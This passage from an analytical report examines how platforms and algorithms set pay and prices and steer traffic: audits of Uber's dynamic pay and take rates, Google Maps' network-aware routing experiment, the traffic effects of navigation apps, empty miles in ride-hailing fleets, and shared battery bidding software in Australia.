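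A fall of 75p would now stand out. This assumes that drivers' good and bad weeks are independent, so the drivers would still have to rule out a slow week across the city. An Oxford audit of Uber, covered in the next section, pooled drivers' data from access requests in this way.

Sharp's report for the TUC calls for collective data rights, which would let unions combine workers' data and would put transparency duties on operators. Unions have also won cases over effects on workers as a group. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a case brought by Italian unions, in which a Bologna court ruled in 2020 that Deliveroo's system unlawfully penalised riders who missed shifts. The system cut their later access to work whether they had been ill, on strike or simply absent, which a single rider might have put down to bad luck.

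The TUC doesn't think transparency is enough. Sharp argues that variable pay undermines collective bargaining because there is no longer a wage rate to negotiate over. The report therefore also calls for an end to dynamic pay and for reform of employment status. Ending dynamic pay would put an outside limit on pay, and if unions won it, drivers would have less need to understand the pay algorithm.

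Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that a system can comply with data protection law and still impose unreasonable targets and unfair schedules. They say that telling workers about a system shortly before installing it gives them no real influence, and they want collective bargaining to cover its introduction and design. They cite an OECD experiment in which consulting workers improved job quality while preserving the productivity gains. The experiment covered only three firms, all in Germany, where employees could draw on a long tradition of works councils. The TUC acknowledges that platform workers are scattered and hard to organise, even though unions have national agreements with some operators.

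Bargaining can harm people who aren't part of it. Existing drivers earn more if the platform stops recruiting, so a union representing them might agree to a waitlist at the expense of people who want the work. Drivers and the company might also settle a pay dispute by raising fares. A deal between an operator and its workforce can share *Π* and *L* more fairly and still make passengers or residents worse off, unless someone represents them too.

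## Who gains and loses when a ride-hailing platform sets both fare and pay

When a platform sets the fare and the driver's pay separately for each trip, it can share any gains with riders and drivers or keep them. Uber has records of every fare and payment, so it could work out which has happened. Outsiders have had to infer the answer, mostly from drivers' records.

### The Oxford audit

*Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (Binns, Stein and colleagues, 2025) analyses 1.5 million trips that 258 British Uber drivers made between 2016 and 2024. For most of that time Uber took a fixed commission, 20% at first and later 25%. In February 2023 it introduced dynamic pricing in London, and it seems to have extended it to the rest of the country by that summer. Dynamic pricing lets the fare and the driver's pay vary independently.

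The data came from subject access requests made on drivers' behalf by Worker Info Exchange, the non-profit that supported drivers in the Amsterdam cases. Uber typically returned more than 40 files for each driver. By then drivers could no longer see passengers' fares in their weekly statements, and Uber barred them from asking passengers. The files contained the fares, but no trip number linked a fare to the driver's payment, so Binns and colleagues matched the two by time.

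They also held a workshop with 15 drivers to decide what to measure. The drivers cared about waiting, which Uber leaves out when it counts working time. Uber counts from the moment a driver accepts a trip to the moment the passenger gets out, whereas a British employment tribunal counted all the time a driver is logged in and available. The audit reports pay both ways:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
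| Pay per hour logged in | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Pay per hour driving to or carrying passengers | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's mean take rate | 25% | about 25% |
| Uber's median take rate | 25% | 29% |
| Uber's surplus per driver hour on trips | £8.47 | £11.70 |

The pay figures compare the year before dynamic pricing with the year after it. They are adjusted for inflation but do not deduct drivers' costs, such as fuel. The surplus is what passengers paid minus what drivers received. The earlier period in the surplus comparison runs from January 2020 to February 2022, because usable fares are missing for the following year.

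Most of the fall in hourly pay came from waiting. Dividing the first row by the second gives a rough figure for utilisation, here the share of logged-in time that drivers spent driving to or carrying passengers:

$$\frac{22.20}{37.01} \approx 60\% \qquad \frac{19.06}{35.91} \approx 53\%$$

If utilisation had stayed at 60%, drivers would have earned about £21.54 per hour logged in, a fall of 66p. Their hourly earnings actually fell by £3.14, so about four-fifths of the loss came from the extra waiting. Drivers at the workshop blamed recruitment, and one put the number of newcomers at 10,000. Adding drivers can lower hourly earnings even if the rate for each trip stays the same, as in the earlier invented example of twenty extra cars.

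### How an average hides a larger share

An Uber spokesman, responding to reports of take rates as high as 47%, said this was "not the case when averaged out over the week" and that the company's share had been stable for years. The audit also found that the mean take rate barely changed, but this mean gives cheap and expensive trips equal weight.

Suppose a driver completes a £10 trip and a £30 trip. Uber keeps £0.50 of the first fare, which is 5%, and £13.50 of the second, which is 45%. The mean of the two take rates is 25%, but Uber keeps 35% of the money:

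$$\frac{5\% + 45\%}{2} = 25\% \qquad \frac{£0.50 + £13.50}{£10 + £30} = 35\%$$

Under the old commission, the driver would have received £30 for the two trips. Now the driver gets £26, and a statement showing the average take rate per trip would look the same as before. In general, if *τ* is the take rate on a trip and *p* is the fare,

$$\frac{\sum \tau p}{\sum p} = \bar{\tau} + \frac{\text{Cov}(\tau, p)}{\bar{p}}$$

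where the bars mark averages across trips. The covariance is positive when the platform takes a bigger percentage of bigger fares. In the example it is £2 and the average fare is £20, which adds ten percentage points.

Binns and colleagues found this pattern in the real data. Uber took a larger share of the fare on more expensive trips, and more than half on some. On the trips with the highest take rates, passengers paid more per minute and drivers earned less per minute. Uber lost money on some other trips because the fare didn't cover the driver's pay. Those trips helped keep the mean take rate at 25% even though the median rose to 29%.

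The 38% rise in surplus per hour is less certain. The study reports no inflation adjustment for this figure, and British prices rose by roughly a fifth to a quarter between the two periods, so inflation could account for half or more of the increase. The earlier period also includes the pandemic. Uber still has to pay its staff and other costs out of the surplus, so it is not profit.

A take rate might also rise with the fare without anyone intending it. Uber's *Comment on Consumer Reports Study* (2026), which concerns the United States, explains that the company sets the rider's price before it knows which driver will come, while the driver's pay depends partly on the distance to the pickup. Suppose drivers receive 60% of the fare plus £2 for the pickup. Uber then keeps £2 of a £10 fare, or 20%, and £10 of a £30 fare, or 33%. Uber's percentage is higher on the long trip because the pickup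 payment is a smaller share of the fare. This is unlikely to explain take rates above 50%. The drivers' files record time spent travelling to passengers, so researchers could test how much of the pattern pickup pay accounts for.

### Drivers who earned less and drivers who earned more

Of the 258 drivers, 114 had worked in every month from a year before the change to a year after it. Their average pay per hour logged in fell from £18.52 to £17.07; 93 earned less and 21 earned more. Binns and colleagues describe this as a larger fall than the fall across all drivers, which can only be true if these figures are not adjusted for inflation. In that case, the real loss was well above the nominal 8%.

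The overall average includes newcomers who joined after the change and earned more than established drivers. Tracking the same drivers before and after the change excludes those newcomers, but it also excludes everyone who quit, and the lowest-paid drivers may have been the most likely to leave.

The winners and losers had earned similar amounts before the change, and their pay then diverged. Sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell would produce this split in any case. The audit's comparison of the two groups' traits is more useful. Neither hours nor years of experience clearly distinguished them, but drivers who kept or raised their pay tended to accept a slightly larger share of the trips Uber offered.

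Drivers also complained that they could no longer tell what a trip would pay. To test this, Binns and colleagues trained a statistical model on one year's trips and used it to predict pay in another year. The model used more than 60 facts about each trip. They scored it by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model trained on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one trained on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

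They take this as a sign that drivers' accumulated knowledge had lost its value, but their own results make that doubtful. A model trained on 2017 scored 0.79 on 2023, and one trained on 2019 scored 0.83 on 2024, so a large part of the old pattern remained. A score of −54 may be partly due to Uber changing the data files in February 2022. Under the new system, a model trained on 2023 scored 0.89 on 2024. Pay seems to be predictable with 60 variables and a large pool of trips, but that is little help to a driver who has 15 seconds to accept an offer.

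### Did dynamic pricing cause the losses?

The audit covered 258 of Britain's approximately 100,000 Uber drivers. They were volunteers who had signed up with a campaigning organisation, and drivers with a grievance may be more likely to sign up. The sample had a similar share of men to the wider workforce but was somewhat younger.

A bigger problem is that other things, including passenger demand, traffic and the number of drivers, changed around the same time. Binns and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't isolate the effect of dynamic pricing on pay or waiting. The University of Oxford was less careful, announcing in its press release that dynamic pricing "has led to" higher fares and lower earnings.

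Hall, Horton and Knoepfle found in the United States that higher fares can increase drivers' waiting time whatever share the platform takes. But in their study hourly pay returned to near its old level within about eight weeks, whereas in the Oxford audit it ended up 14% lower. Something else must have contributed to the difference in Britain. Perhaps more people wanted to drive, the year before the change was unusually good, or Uber was paying drivers a smaller share of fares.

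The date of the change is also uncertain. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber’s dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?* says that Uber made its British commissions variable in 2022. If so, the audit's "before" year already includes some of the new system, so the comparison could understate the system's effect. The missing fares for that year would have helped to settle this.

### American estimates of Uber's share

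In early 2022, Uber began setting drivers' pay trip by trip in many US cities, under the name upfront pricing, instead of paying fixed rates per mile and per minute. Amos Toh of Human Rights Watch warned in The Markup's *Secretive Algorithm Will Now Determine Uber Driver Pay in Many Cities* (2022) that such a system could learn the lowest pay each driver would accept. Toh added that there was no evidence Uber was doing this, and that secrecy made it impossible to check.

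Len Sherman, who teaches at Columbia Business School, has produced the most widely quoted estimates since then. He first estimated that Uber's take rate was about 32% when upfront pricing began and 42% by the end of 2024, according to *Unpacking Uber Lyfts Take Rates* (2025) by NELP, an American labour advocacy group. Business Insider's *Uber’s Take Rate Surpasses 50%, Affecting Driver Income* (2026) describes his second study, which used nine years of records from three drivers in Dallas, Miami and Tampa, covering about 50,000 trips. A decade ago Uber took no more than 20% of these drivers' fares, and their pay rose and fell with what riders paid. Pay and fares began to diverge in 2019, and diverged much faster from 2022. In 2026 the take rate passed 50% in some cities.

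The fifty thousand trips come from only three drivers, a very small sample for describing American drivers. The records show convincingly how those three drivers' share changed, but they can't show whether drivers in Chicago or Phoenix had the same experience.

FairFare is a tool that lets drivers pool their records. Calacci, Nagaraj Rao and colleagues (*FairFare*, 2025) built it with a Colorado drivers' union and collected records of 76,625 Uber trips from 45 drivers. They first considered putting a code in each car for passengers to scan and report their fare, but union members feared they could lose their accounts if a passenger complained. Instead, drivers linked their Uber accounts through Argyle, a payroll data service, which supplied both the fare and the driver's pay. The researchers checked these figures by taking a few rides with one another.

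Uber kept 30% of these fares on average. Its share peaked at about 44% around 2021–22 and then fell to about 24% in 2024, while Sherman's figure rose to 42% over the same period. Surveyed drivers guessed that Uber kept 55%, when its average share for them was 33%, and thought 21% would be fair. Calacci and colleagues removed trips on which Uber lost money and ignored bonuses paid to drivers. Both choices make Uber's share look larger, so they can't explain the low figure for 2024. Differences between cities might explain it, since Uber acknowledges that it tests prices in ways its website doesn't describe, and so might chance, since there were so few drivers.

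Uber puts its share of fares far below Sherman's estimate. In January 2026, it said it had kept 21% of each fare on average in the third quarter of 2025. It says its US share has been around 20% for years. Uber calculates its share after deducting insurance, which the states require for ride-hailing trips. In December 2025, insurance took 15% of the average fare in Texas, 17% in Florida and 31% in California.

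Whether insurance is deducted explains part of the disagreement. If Uber keeps 20% of the fare after paying for insurance in every state, it keeps about 35% before insurance in Texas, 37% in Florida and 51% in California. Sherman's three drivers worked in Texas and Florida, so insurance leaves at least 13 points of a take rate above 50% unexplained. In Colorado, where insurance took 14% of the fare, the same calculation gives 34%, ten points more than FairFare found a year earlier.

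Insurance should be deducted, like any other cost, to work out how much Uber earns from a trip, but not to work out how much of the passenger's money reaches the driver. *Taking Seattle for a Ride* (2025) objects that drivers have to absorb rising costs of their own, such as fuel, repairs and depreciation, and can't subtract them from their share. The real cost of the insurance is also hard to determine. According to Jalopnik's *Uber's Rising Rideshare Fares Aren't Helping Its Drivers With Inflation*, the money goes to Aleka, an insurer that Uber set up for itself and that, unlike a listed insurer, doesn't publish its payouts. If Aleka charges more than it pays out, some of the "cost" is Uber's profit.

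Another source suggests that platforms' share of the fare rose recently. Gridwise's *The 2026 Annual Gig Mobility Report* (2026), from a firm whose app drivers use to track their earnings, found that American riders paid nearly 10% more in 2025, while platform fees per trip rose by more than 33% and drivers' gross pay per trip by 3.6%. If fees and pay make up the whole fare, these growth rates imply that the platforms' share rose from about 22% to about 26%. The starting point is close to Uber's figure, but a share that rises four points in a year isn't stable. Insurance might account for some of the rise, since The Drive's *20% of Your Uber Fare Actually Goes to Insurance Alone* reports another Gridwise study in which insurance took more than a fifth of the fare.

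### What outsiders can see

Outsiders have been auditing Uber for more than a decade. In 2015 Le Chen, Alan Mislove and Christo Wilson studied surge pricing in large American cities by running many copies of the passenger app, which shows prices and nearby cars but not what drivers earn. Rideshare Drivers United, a drivers' group in California, analysed 12,000 rides by 55 drivers and calculated that the drivers made $6.20 an hour after expenses.

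Other researchers have used the trip records that New York and Chicago require companies to disclose. Akshat Pandey and Aylin Caliskan found in 2021 that fares affected some neighbourhoods more heavily than others. Abel Brodeur and Kerry Nield compared New York taxi, Lyft and Uber rides in different weather, and Binns and colleagues cite the result as evidence that dynamic pricing can reduce drivers' income. City records cover everyone, so they avoid the problem of relying on volunteers. But few cities require them, and Calacci and colleagues note that the records contain little information about how the software works or the bonuses and targets platforms use to steer drivers.

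For the most recent audit, Consumer Reports, an American consumer organisation, asked volunteers to request the same journeys at about the same time. On 14 of 15 routes, it found at least two groups of prices 5% or more apart. In a separate test, it put riders and drivers in one room and recorded Uber's share of the fare when they were matched. Uber denies setting personalised prices for riders. It says that prices can change within seconds, that a burst of requests from one place looks like a surge in demand, and that drivers standing next to their passengers earn almost nothing for the pickup. The last point is a strong objection to the shares recorded in this experiment, but a weaker one to the results of the Oxford audit and FairFare, which used ordinary trips.

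| Method | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Subject access requests | Fares, pay and waiting over many years, from the company's own files | Drivers who don't volunteer; how long riders waited |
| Linked driver accounts | Fares, fees and pay, updated daily | Lyft fares; bonuses, in FairFare's calculation |
| City trip records | All recorded trips in a city | Places without a disclosure law; most of the software's workings |
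| Staged requests | Prices for nearly identical trips | Normal pickup distances |
| Company averages | Every trip | Whatever the company chooses not to break down |

None of these methods can show what a driver would have been offered under a different pay rule. They also can't easily show whether Uber pays two drivers differently for the same trip because of their past behaviour. On a call with investors in February 2024, Uber's chief executive described offering "the right trip at the right price to the right driver", based partly on drivers' behaviour. That could mean giving drivers trips towards home at the end of a shift, but it could also mean finding out who will work for less.

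### The 2026 claim for damages

A Dutch court may have to calculate drivers' losses. Richardson's *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay* (2026) reports that Worker Info Exchange International brought a collective action in Amsterdam in September 2026 for Uber drivers in seven countries. The group argues that Uber sets pay and assigns trips without human involvement, in breach of the GDPR, and seeks compensation and an end to the practice. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026). A January 2026 ruling in Amsterdam concerned whether drivers are employees and left the pay system unchanged.

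Oxera, an economics consultancy hired by the claimants, estimates that affected drivers have lost an average of £5,300 a year in Britain since 2021, or £3.44 an hour in real terms, and €7,500 a year in the Netherlands since 2022.

These averages for "affected" drivers cover only those who lost income, who made up 66.7% of drivers in the British data and 48% in the Dutch, according to Stichting WIE International's court summary, *Uittreksel van een dagvaarding in een collectieve actie*. If two drivers gain £1,000 and two lose £1,000, the average loss among the losers is £1,000, although the four together have lost nothing. Across all the British drivers in the data, the average loss can't have been more than about £3,560, and it was smaller if the other third gained. In the Dutch data, slightly more than half the drivers lost nothing, which is roughly what ordinary good and bad years would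 produce.

The British result agrees better with the Oxford audit, where 82% of the drivers tracked before and after the change earned less afterward. But the two aren't fully independent, because Oxera's data also came from access requests through Worker Info Exchange and the samples may share many drivers.

### The data that would settle it

To measure what dynamic pricing did, someone would have to compare places that had switched with similar places that had not:

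$$\text{effect} = (\text{change where Uber switched}) - (\text{change where it had not yet switched})$$

If hourly pay fell by £3 in the first group and by £2 in the second over the same months, dynamic pricing would account for only £1 of the fall. Uber must have the exact dates when British cities changed over, but it hasn't announced them. Even with the dates, the comparison would cover only a short period, because the rollout took a few months and drivers need about two months to adjust their hours.

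Uber could get better evidence from an experiment that randomly assigned some cities to a fixed commission and others to variable pay for at least six months. DiDi's method of switching a city back and forth every three hours would not work here, because people take longer than that to decide whether to start or quit driving. Uber would also have to keep recruitment the same in both groups, or at least record it, to separate the effect of the pay rule from the effect of adding drivers.

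For every driver in those cities, including those who quit, the records would need to show when they were logged in, which offers they declined, how far they drove to each pickup, and what they earned with bonuses. They would also need to show fares before and after discounts, and insurance costs based on both claims paid and premiums charged. Adding up these amounts across trips, rather than averaging percentages, would show how much of riders' money reached drivers.

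Passengers in the Oxford study paid more, but judging the full effect on riders also requires data on how long they waited and how many people opened the app and gave up. The drivers' files don't record either. If variable pay got a car to someone who would otherwise have gone without a ride, part of what drivers lost may have gone to that passenger and not to Uber.

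## Whether routing apps and car fleets can serve the whole road network

Google Maps normally looks for the best route for the person asking. In ten US cities, Google tested whether the app could also speed up traffic for everyone else, and published the results in the journal Nature Cities in 2026. Traffic got slightly faster. It is less clear that an operator would choose to do this permanently, because it sells a fast trip to its own users and much of the benefit goes to other people.

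### Google's experiment

Arora and Kreidieh explain that Google's researchers chose about 100 road segments in each city with a history of heavy traffic or recurring jams. On treatment days, the app penalized those segments when choosing routes, and sent trips around them if another route had a similar travel time and used similar types of road. On control days, it worked normally. The app alternated between the two versions in each city over six months, and the change affected the suggested route on under 2% of trips.

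In an invented example, the motorway through the centre takes 24 minutes and the ring road takes 25. The app would normally suggest the motorway, but if it adds a two-minute penalty for a jammed stretch, it counts the motorway as 26 minutes and suggests the ring road. The driver loses about a minute, and the cars that would have been behind them on the motorway get through a little sooner.

Google changed routing for whole cities at a time because drivers who keep their usual route also benefit when others leave it. If it had rerouted a random half of trips and compared them with the rest, both groups would have used the same improved roads, and the comparison would have missed most of the effect.

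| Measure | Median change on treatment days |
|---|---|
| Speed on the targeted segments | about +2% |
| Fuel used per mile on the targeted segments | −0.5% to −1% |
| Speed on all affected segments | about +0.35% |
| Speed on all affected segments at peak times | about +0.5% |

The affected segments include the roads that took the diverted cars, so the experiment did more than relocate congestion. In Atlanta, traffic shifted from the central highway to a larger number of roads around the edge of the region, with only a small increase on each.

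A speed gain of 0.35% saves about four seconds on a 20-minute trip. That is tiny for one driver, but even perfect tolls saved only about 1% to 9% of travel time in Paul and colleagues' models. The first few reroutings also tend to save more time than later ones. In Pigou's two-road example, rerouting the first fifth of the drivers who need to switch produces 36% of the possible saving.

Google chose segments where rerouting was likely to help, so the gain would probably be smaller on ordinary roads. Alternating by day also hides reactions that take longer to develop. If the motorway were faster every day, some people who now avoid it or travel earlier would come back and use up part of the gain.

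### Who pays for the detour

Arora and Kreidieh report road speeds, but not how much time the rerouted drivers lost. Some trips can take longer even when traffic speeds up. Roepel (2026), in *The Reason Why Google Maps Sometimes Gives You A Bad Route*, reports that travel times fell by 0.7% for cars in the congested areas, but this figure combines drivers who stayed on their usual route with those the app sent elsewhere. Fuel per mile also leaves out any extra distance that rerouted drivers travel. If 2% of trips became 5% longer, total distance would rise by 0.1% and cancel part of the fuel saving.

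To see why this matters for a voluntary scheme, suppose 1,000 drivers each make a 20-minute trip and an app guides 300 of them. The app reroutes 20 of those 300, who lose a minute each. The other 980 drivers travel 0.35% faster, as in Google's experiment, and save 4.2 seconds each.

| Group | Drivers | Total time saved |
|---|---|---|
| Rerouted users of the app | 20 | −20 minutes |
| The app's other users | 280 | +20 minutes |
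| Drivers who don't use the app | 700 | +49 minutes |

Drivers as a whole save 49 minutes, but the app's own users break even, so the entire net benefit goes to people who don't use it. In general, let *L* be the time that rerouted drivers lose, *G* the time that all other drivers gain, and *s* the app's share of those other drivers. Then

$$\text{all drivers gain if } G > L \qquad \text{the app's own users gain if } sG > L$$

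Rerouting a different 20 people each day would spread the loss more fairly but would not change the total loss. Each user would take a detour on one trip in 15 and gain only as much time as they lost over the year. If the app guided all 1,000 drivers, each would take a detour on one trip in 50 and save a net average of about three seconds per trip. A dominant app therefore has a better reason than a small one to route for the whole network, although dominance brings the problems of market power.

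Even then, users notice their own detour much more easily than a four-second saving, and some may switch apps. Google could decide that lower emissions or good relations with cities are worth that risk, and it did run the experiment. But Roepel describes the experiment as a one-off test, and Google had not made it standard by July 2026, when Arora and Kreidieh published their account.

Arora and Kreidieh don't mention asking the cities for permission or telling drivers about the test. The detours were probably short, and companies often test app changes without telling users. But this change also affected people who had never installed the app, such as residents near the roads that took the extra cars.

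### Whether apps concentrate traffic or spread it

Navigation apps may have partly caused some of the jams that Google tried to relieve. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, by Giuliano Cornacchia and three colleagues in Italy, simulates the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome. They used GPS records from private cars to estimate where people drive, requested routes for those trips from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom, and ran the trips through a simulator that models queues and junctions. They repeated the simulation, raising the share of drivers who followed an app from zero to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers took roughly the fastest route, with random errors.

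| City | Fall in number of road segments used, if everyone follows an app | Share of drivers on an app at which emissions were lowest, in heavy traffic | Main roads' share of emissions, from no app use to full use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florence | 12–14% | 70–80% | 18% → 36% |
| Milan | 4–7% | 60–100%, depending on the app | 10% → 26% |
| Rome | 10–14% | 20–70%, depending on the app | 26% → 34% |

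As more drivers followed an app, the number of road segments in use rose by about 1% at most, then fell once the share of drivers using one passed a point between 25% and 50%. The apps helped everyone at first by moving some drivers onto better routes, but as use grew they gave too many people similar advice. In Rome, where the apps favoured roads that were already busy, emissions in heavy traffic eventually rose above the level without apps, by 2.2% with Google Maps and 9.1% with Bing Maps. In Milan, Google Maps and TomTom still cut emissions by 19% to 22% when everyone used them.

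Cornacchia and colleagues then reproduced the pattern on an artificial grid of streets. When all the cars had the same origin and destination, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. When a second stream of traffic crossed the first, the fastest routes met in the middle, and emissions stopped falling. TomTom's eco-routing option weighs fuel use against travel time, but it too picks the best route for each driver separately, and it did not avoid the problem in the three cities.

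The simulations probably exaggerate the concentration. Cornacchia and colleagues requested routes for future dates, so the apps based them on typical traffic. An app with live data would start diverting drivers once a jam formed. The result also depends on how drivers without an app choose their routes. In the main simulations, they overestimated the travel time on each road by a random factor of up to five, which scattered them across the network. Real drivers may mostly stay on main roads they know. But the results held when the maximum factor was three or seven, and Cornacchia and colleagues think the true effect is probably larger than they found, because apps and drivers keep reacting to each other.

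Studies of live routing often describe traffic spreading out. Cabannes (2022) concludes in a Berkeley doctoral thesis, *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic*, that real-time information spread congestion through the network. Jérôme Thai, Nicolas Laurent-Brouty and Alexandre Bayen modelled Los Angeles in a paper quoted by Boing Boing (2018). In their model, total miles driven fell as more drivers followed an app, but many more people spent 10 to 20 minutes of their trip on small roads. Those roads normally carry little traffic, so a modest number of extra cars can jam a residential street. Bayen later worked with Google on its experiment.

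Both accounts can be right. The fastest route usually follows main roads when they are flowing, but when they jam, live routing searches for a way around. Italian cities also restrict traffic in some central zones, and the apps already account for these restrictions, which may have kept simulated cars off streets they would have used in Los Angeles.

Routing apps can still benefit drivers. Cornacchia and colleagues cite a Google simulation of Salt Lake City in which the company's routing cut average travel time by 6.5%. *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024) reports another simulation, in which traffic improved when 30% to 60% of drivers followed live routing. The evidence suggests that individual routing helps a good deal at first but then reaches a limit, which varies between cities.

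### Towns and governments push back

In Leonia, a small town in New Jersey, commuters following Waze and other apps caused congestion that residents had rarely seen before. The town responded by closing 60 public roads to non-local drivers during rush hour. *Roads for Residents Only* (Brazeal, 2018) reports that traffic became calmer and that parents of young children were among the strongest supporters. But small businesses complained of losing customers, and residents found it hard to have visitors from out of town.

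Like New York's outside limits on pay, Leonia's ban worked without the apps' cooperation or any knowledge of their software. It also shut out drivers who would have caused little harm. *Why traffic apps make congestion worse* (Sanders, 2018) reports that other places tried similar bans, and that some residents put up fake detour signs or tried to trick the apps into avoiding their streets. If one town keeps the cars out, they may go through the next town instead.

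A French law of August 2021 bars navigation services from encouraging the mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic. Its implementing decree of August 2022 lets local traffic authorities classify roads as secondary, and a national map database is meant to pass these classifications to the apps. Services must also show the greenhouse gases and air pollutants emitted on each suggested route, according to Climate Change Laws of the World's *Decree No 2022-1119 relating to digital travel assistance services* (2022).

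The decree is weaker than the law sounds, because it only requires apps to "endeavour" to suggest routes that avoid the mass use of secondary roads. Apps may disregard a road's secondary status when an event such as an accident, roadworks, a closure or bad weather disrupts the main network. Ordinary rush-hour congestion, when drivers are most tempted to take shortcuts, is not among the permitted events.

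In May 2023, nine months after the decree, the French deputy Dominique Potier told the government in *Circulation routière sur les territoires et assistants de navigation* that apps were still choosing the shortest or fastest route and sending heavy traffic past schools and through narrow streets. He asked how the government would enforce the rules. Its reply that October named no company that it had investigated or fined. It described a planned online portal for local authorities to edit the map database, and a system for lorry restrictions that was still in development. The lorry system would eventually let authorities see which restrictions the apps had taken into account and report the ones they had missed. Until towns can enter their roads in the database, they will find it hard to show that an app has ignored them.

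A rule about road types also can't prevent harm from bad data. In September 2026, Google Maps wrongly showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. Loupia (2026) reports in *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* that residents of three villages could not get out. France's exception for closures would have allowed a detour like this if the A9 had really been closed.

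The French law favours concentrating traffic on main roads, which worries Cornacchia and colleagues because it exposes people who live beside highways, often on the edge of a city, to more noise and pollution. Spreading traffic out can reduce the total harm, but it can also bring congestion to some quiet streets that had none. Google avoided the worst of this conflict by using roads of a similar type, but a city that wanted larger gains would have to decide which neighbourhoods should take the traffic.

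Cities can influence the routes apps recommend without changing the apps. *A computational framework for quantifying route diversification in road networks* (2025) reports simulations in which changing speed limits on the roads that attract the most traffic made drivers' routes more varied while keeping travel efficient. Every app that accounts for speed limits would adjust its routes, including any that refused to cooperate with the city.

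### Ride-hailing fleets and empty miles

A ride-hailing platform chooses where cars go as well as which roads they take, and its cars drive many miles without a passenger. In the San Francisco simulation in *A survey on the impacts of recommender systems*, about half of all miles were empty. Since 2025, New York's pay formula has used an assumed share of 31.5%, or about 46 empty miles for every 100 with a passenger.

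At that rate, a five-mile ride comes with 2.3 empty miles, so the car drives 7.3 miles in total. This adds 2.3 miles of traffic if the passenger would otherwise have driven, and 7.3 if the passenger would have taken a bus that runs anyway. The effect on congestion therefore depends heavily on what people would have done without the service, which helps explain why the studies in Hall's review disagreed so widely.

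A company that owns driverless cars has more reason to cut empty miles than a platform whose drivers bear the cost of their own fuel and time, because it pays for the electricity and wear itself. But it still isn't charged for the delay its cars cause others. Suppose an empty car costs 20p a mile to run and parking costs £3 an hour. In traffic moving at 10 miles an hour, circling the block costs £2 an hour, which is cheaper than parking. At 20 miles an hour, circling would cost £4 an hour, so the car would park. The fleet therefore has most reason to circle when the streets are most crowded. A charge of 15p a mile on crowded streets would raise the cost of circling at 10 miles an hour to £3.50 an hour, making parking cheaper.

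Driverless fleets also remove an obstacle to better routing, because the cars follow instructions. A fleet has some reason to use that control well, since its cars delay one another. If it has a share *s* of the cars on a road with *x* cars and travel time *t(x)*, the cost it counts for one more car is roughly

$$t(x) + s\,x\,t'(x)$$

The second term is the fleet's share of the delay that the extra car causes. If that delay totals six minutes, a fleet with 5% of the traffic counts 18 seconds, while one with half the traffic counts three minutes. Small fleets would therefore choose routes much as individual drivers do now.

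*Randomized routing strategies of fleets of CAVs may prove market efficient* (2026) proposes that automated fleets choose partly at random between routes so that their cars don't all crowd onto the same one. The main simulations use simplified formulas for how traffic slows cars down, and a more realistic test covers just 150 vehicles and two equivalent routes. These conditions are much simpler than those in a city where several fleets compete for the same passengers.

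Safety rules can also change where a fleet drives. *Waymos Get Kicked Off California Freeways Again After Viral Incident on I-280* (Barmann, 2026) reports that in November 2026 California ordered Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, to suspend all freeway service after one of its cars failed to recognise a police blockade. Waymo trips that would have used a freeway now have to use city streets, if they happen at all.

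### Testing whether voluntary routing is enough

Google could answer much of the question by repeating its experiment for longer. It could leave network-aware routing on for a year in some randomly chosen cities and off in others, which would give commuters time to change their habits. It could also increase the share of rerouted trips from 2% to 5% and then 10% to find out where the gains level off. In *Understanding congested travel in urban areas*, Çolak, Lima and González simulated central routing that gave different weights to the common good, and found that a moderate weight was enough to save significant time. An operator would have to try such routing to find out whether real drivers would accept it.

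The results would need to include how many minutes each rerouted driver lost, how often the same drivers took the detour, and whether they used the app less afterwards. Cities could place their own traffic counters on side streets, including streets where few drivers use Google Maps, and record noise and crashes as well as speed. For driverless fleets, cities would need the miles each car drove empty, by street and time of day.

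If drivers kept using the app, side streets stayed quiet and Google kept the system on voluntarily, there would be little reason to require it by law. A city might still want a toll, because rerouting drivers gives them no reason to leave their cars at home. *The Network-Wide Effects of Congestion Pricing* (Cook, Kreidieh and colleagues, 2026) found, using Google Maps data, that New York's $9 toll raised speeds by 11% inside the charging zone and also made many trips outside it faster.

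## Whether shared bidding software weakens competition in electricity

Batteries with different owners are supposed to compete on price in Australia's electricity market, but they often get their bids from the same software, which may weaken competition. In August 2026, Eschenbaum reported that batteries using the two most common software products often held back power when selling it would have hurt the earnings of other batteries using the same product. That month, Australia's energy regulator reported that prices had fallen and that it saw no sign of sustained market power.

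### From stored energy to a bid

An invented example with two auctions shows how an autobidder values stored energy. A battery holds 50 megawatt-hours, which it can sell at either six or seven in the evening. The software forecasts that the price at seven is equally likely to be $100 or $260. Waiting is worth $180 on average, so the software offers the energy at six at a price of $180. If the wind then picks up and the chance of a $260 price falls to a quarter, waiting is worth only $140, and the software lowers its offer.

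For a whole evening, the calculation works backwards from the last auction. Leaving out some details, the value of holding *S* megawatt-hours at time *t* is

$$V_t(S) = \max_{S'}\,\big\{\text{profit now} + \mathbb{E}\,[V_{t+1}(S')]\big\}$$

where *S′* is the energy left for the next auction and the expectation averages over what the market might do next. The cost of selling one more megawatt-hour now is the future value that the battery gives up, adjusted for energy losses and wear.

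The software then has to fit this value to the market's rules. The owner's price levels are fixed for the day, so to offer at $180 the software moves megawatts into the nearest level, which it can do separately for each of the day's 288 auctions. It also has to choose between selling energy and keeping capacity free for a second market, in which AEMO pays batteries to help keep the grid's frequency stable.

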